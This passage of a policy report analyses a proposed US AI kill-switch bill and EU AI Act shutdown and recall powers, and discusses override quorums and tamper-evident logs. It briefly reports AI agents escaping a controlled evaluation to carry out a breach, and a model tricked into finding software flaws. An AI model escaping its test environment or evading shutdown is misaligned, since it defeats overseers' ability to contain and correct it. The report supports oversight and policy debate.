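*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presented the bill as a response to both the Hugging Face breach and the June episode, but the bill as written might not have applied to either.

The breach began in an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. But it does not define "other structured testing", and the evaluation would fit most ordinary meanings of that phrase. Anadolu Agency also doubts that the breach would have triggered the emergency power.

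The bill's limit to systems offered to others is another obstacle to applying it here. One of the two models was unreleased and had no users outside OpenAI. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, could have come under the bill only if it met the revenue test.

The emergency power would have come too late anyway. OpenAI discovered its own role on 20 July, a week after the attack. Its report to the government would have been due on 4 August, after the company had shut down the models. A better definition could at least have made the report compulsory, for example by excluding a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

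The events behind the June order were even less like a covered incident under the bill. Nobody had reported deaths or large losses, and tricking a model into finding software flaws is not clearly a loss of control. The bill amends only the Homeland Security Act, so the Commerce Department could presumably use export controls again without a covered incident.

### The European rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a stop button for high-risk systems, and the Act also gives the Commission a power of its own. The stop-button requirement does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. It postponed the requirement for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital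 Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for high-risk systems built into regulated products. A program that ranks job applicants will therefore need a stop function in about a year. The retailer's database agent will probably not need one, because copying customer records is not normally a high-risk use.

Under *Article 93* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". It may also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk in the EU. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can first open a structured dialogue with the provider. A copy of the official text gives 2 August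 2026 as the article's starting date.

A recital in the Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), lists these requests among the means of enforcing it, which suggests they are not merely voluntary. The Commission would not have to wait for deaths or a loss of control, so its grounds are broader than those in the American bill. However, Article 93 gives it power over the market. Withdrawing a model stops its supply to new customers, and a recall is meant to reach existing ones, but neither necessarily stops a company from running the model in its own laboratory.

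EU law therefore has a gap similar to the one in the American bill. The Next Web reported in September that it was unsettled whether the Act's duty to report serious incidents covered the internal model behind the Hugging Face breach. It was also unknown whether the Commission had used its new power, because the AI Office publishes nothing about this.

### Objections to a government off-switch

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a compulsory kill switch for communications technology would be "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused". Congress considered a similar emergency power over the internet in 2010, but the proposal failed, partly because critics feared it would threaten free speech and create a single point of failure.

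The power to suspend individual accounts seems the easiest to abuse, since an official could use it against a newspaper or an opposition campaign without affecting anyone else. Under the bill, companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as likely to break the law or even the company's terms of service. The bill doesn't make clear whether they would have to suspend such an account when no covered incident had occurred.

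Supporters can reply that the June order already showed what the government could do without such a law. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Defined triggers, a report to Congress and court review would improve on an unexplained letter. However, these protections would be slow. A company that petitioned two days after receiving an order might wait another five days for an answer from the same official who had issued it. Only the court would be independent, and the bill sets no deadline for its decision.

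Thierer also expects companies to do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety, which he calls "a sort of false baseline of safety". This is plausible because the bill sets no time limit for a shutdown. A company that takes five hours to stop a model could satisfy the same general requirement as one that takes 35 seconds. But a minimum standard lowers safety only if companies would otherwise have done more. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, points out that no law now guarantees that developers can shut their systems down. CISA could also tighten its rules each year, and states could demand more unless Congress prevents them, which Lieu opposes.

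Thierer also worries that the bill could put American companies at a disadvantage, because American law does not govern Chinese systems. The bill's definition of a covered company does not mention nationality, so it could apply to a large foreign provider, although enforcement abroad would be difficult. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that reliable shutdown controls would help American companies win customers, but neither he nor Thierer offers figures.

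A shutdown can also harm people uninvolved in the incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that rely on a model. If a hospital uses a model to sort urgent messages, an overnight shutdown could delay treatment. The bill would require Homeland Security to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. It does not explicitly require this for emergency orders, which need only be proportionate.

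Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so some customers could switch to one of them. Even so, a hospital would have to test its software with the replacement before an emergency. An earlier version of the same model may have the fault that led to the shutdown.

No government order can switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public. The bill would apply to a large company that sells access to such a model, but not to a small company or a person running it at home. When CISA updates the definitions, it would have to consider how companies release their weights. It could then bring more developers under the law, but not other people's copies. The bill would still cover the most powerful models as long as companies keep those weights private. A government worried about public weights would have to act before companies release them.

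### Overrides that redirect a system

Someone who can only stop a system can cause disruption, but cannot use the system for their own purposes. An override that redirects the system gives its holder whatever power the system has. Suppose a dishonest manager at the retailer controls an override for the database agent. If he can only stop the agent, the worst he can do is leave the copy unfinished. If he can also give it new instructions, he can have it send him the customers' addresses, using credentials he does not have. Similarly, someone who can only stop a fleet of driverless taxis can block streets, but someone who can redirect the fleet can choose where thousands of vehicles go.

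Redirection is also easier to hide than a shutdown. Customers notice within minutes that a model has stopped answering, but may never notice that someone has altered its answers on one political subject. Activation steering could make such a change without leaving a trace in the written instructions.

The measures listed in the AI Kill Switch Act mostly reduce what a model can do, and none lets the Secretary choose its answers. Moving services to an earlier version comes closest, because that version may answer differently. However, under the bill, an order "may include" the main listed actions, which does not expressly rule out others. A sentence limiting orders to slowing, restricting or stopping a system, or replacing it with a tested backup, would rule out any other action.

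A quorum makes it harder for one person to misuse an override. A sensible rule would let one engineer stop the database agent but require three of five key holders to redirect it. But if one manager can dismiss all five, they may only carry out his decision. The bill's consultation requirement does not create a quorum, because neither the Secretary of Commerce nor the Director of National Intelligence could block an order. Both also serve under the same president as the Secretary of Homeland Security.

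Logs help expose misuse that a quorum fails to prevent. A useful log records who gave each command, when, why and with what result. It must also be hard to alter. One method is to give each entry a check number calculated from the entry and the previous check number.

In a toy version, the software adds each log entry to the previous check number, multiplies the sum by 7 and keeps the last two digits. Starting from zero, the entries 12, 30 and 5 give the check numbers 84, 98 and 21. If someone later changes the 12 to 13, the check numbers become 91, 47 and 64. An outside auditor who had written down the 21 would see that the log had changed. A forger could get back to 21 in this version by altering another entry, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with the functions real systems use.

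Someone outside the organisation must also be able to read the log. In September, OpenAI did not give two members of Congress the logs they had requested of the July breach, and one of the members, Greg Casar, called this deeply concerning. The AI Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security demand such records by subpoena. But freedom-of-information laws would not cover the non-public information that companies submit, so the public would depend largely on Congress and the courts to find out whether the department had misused its power.
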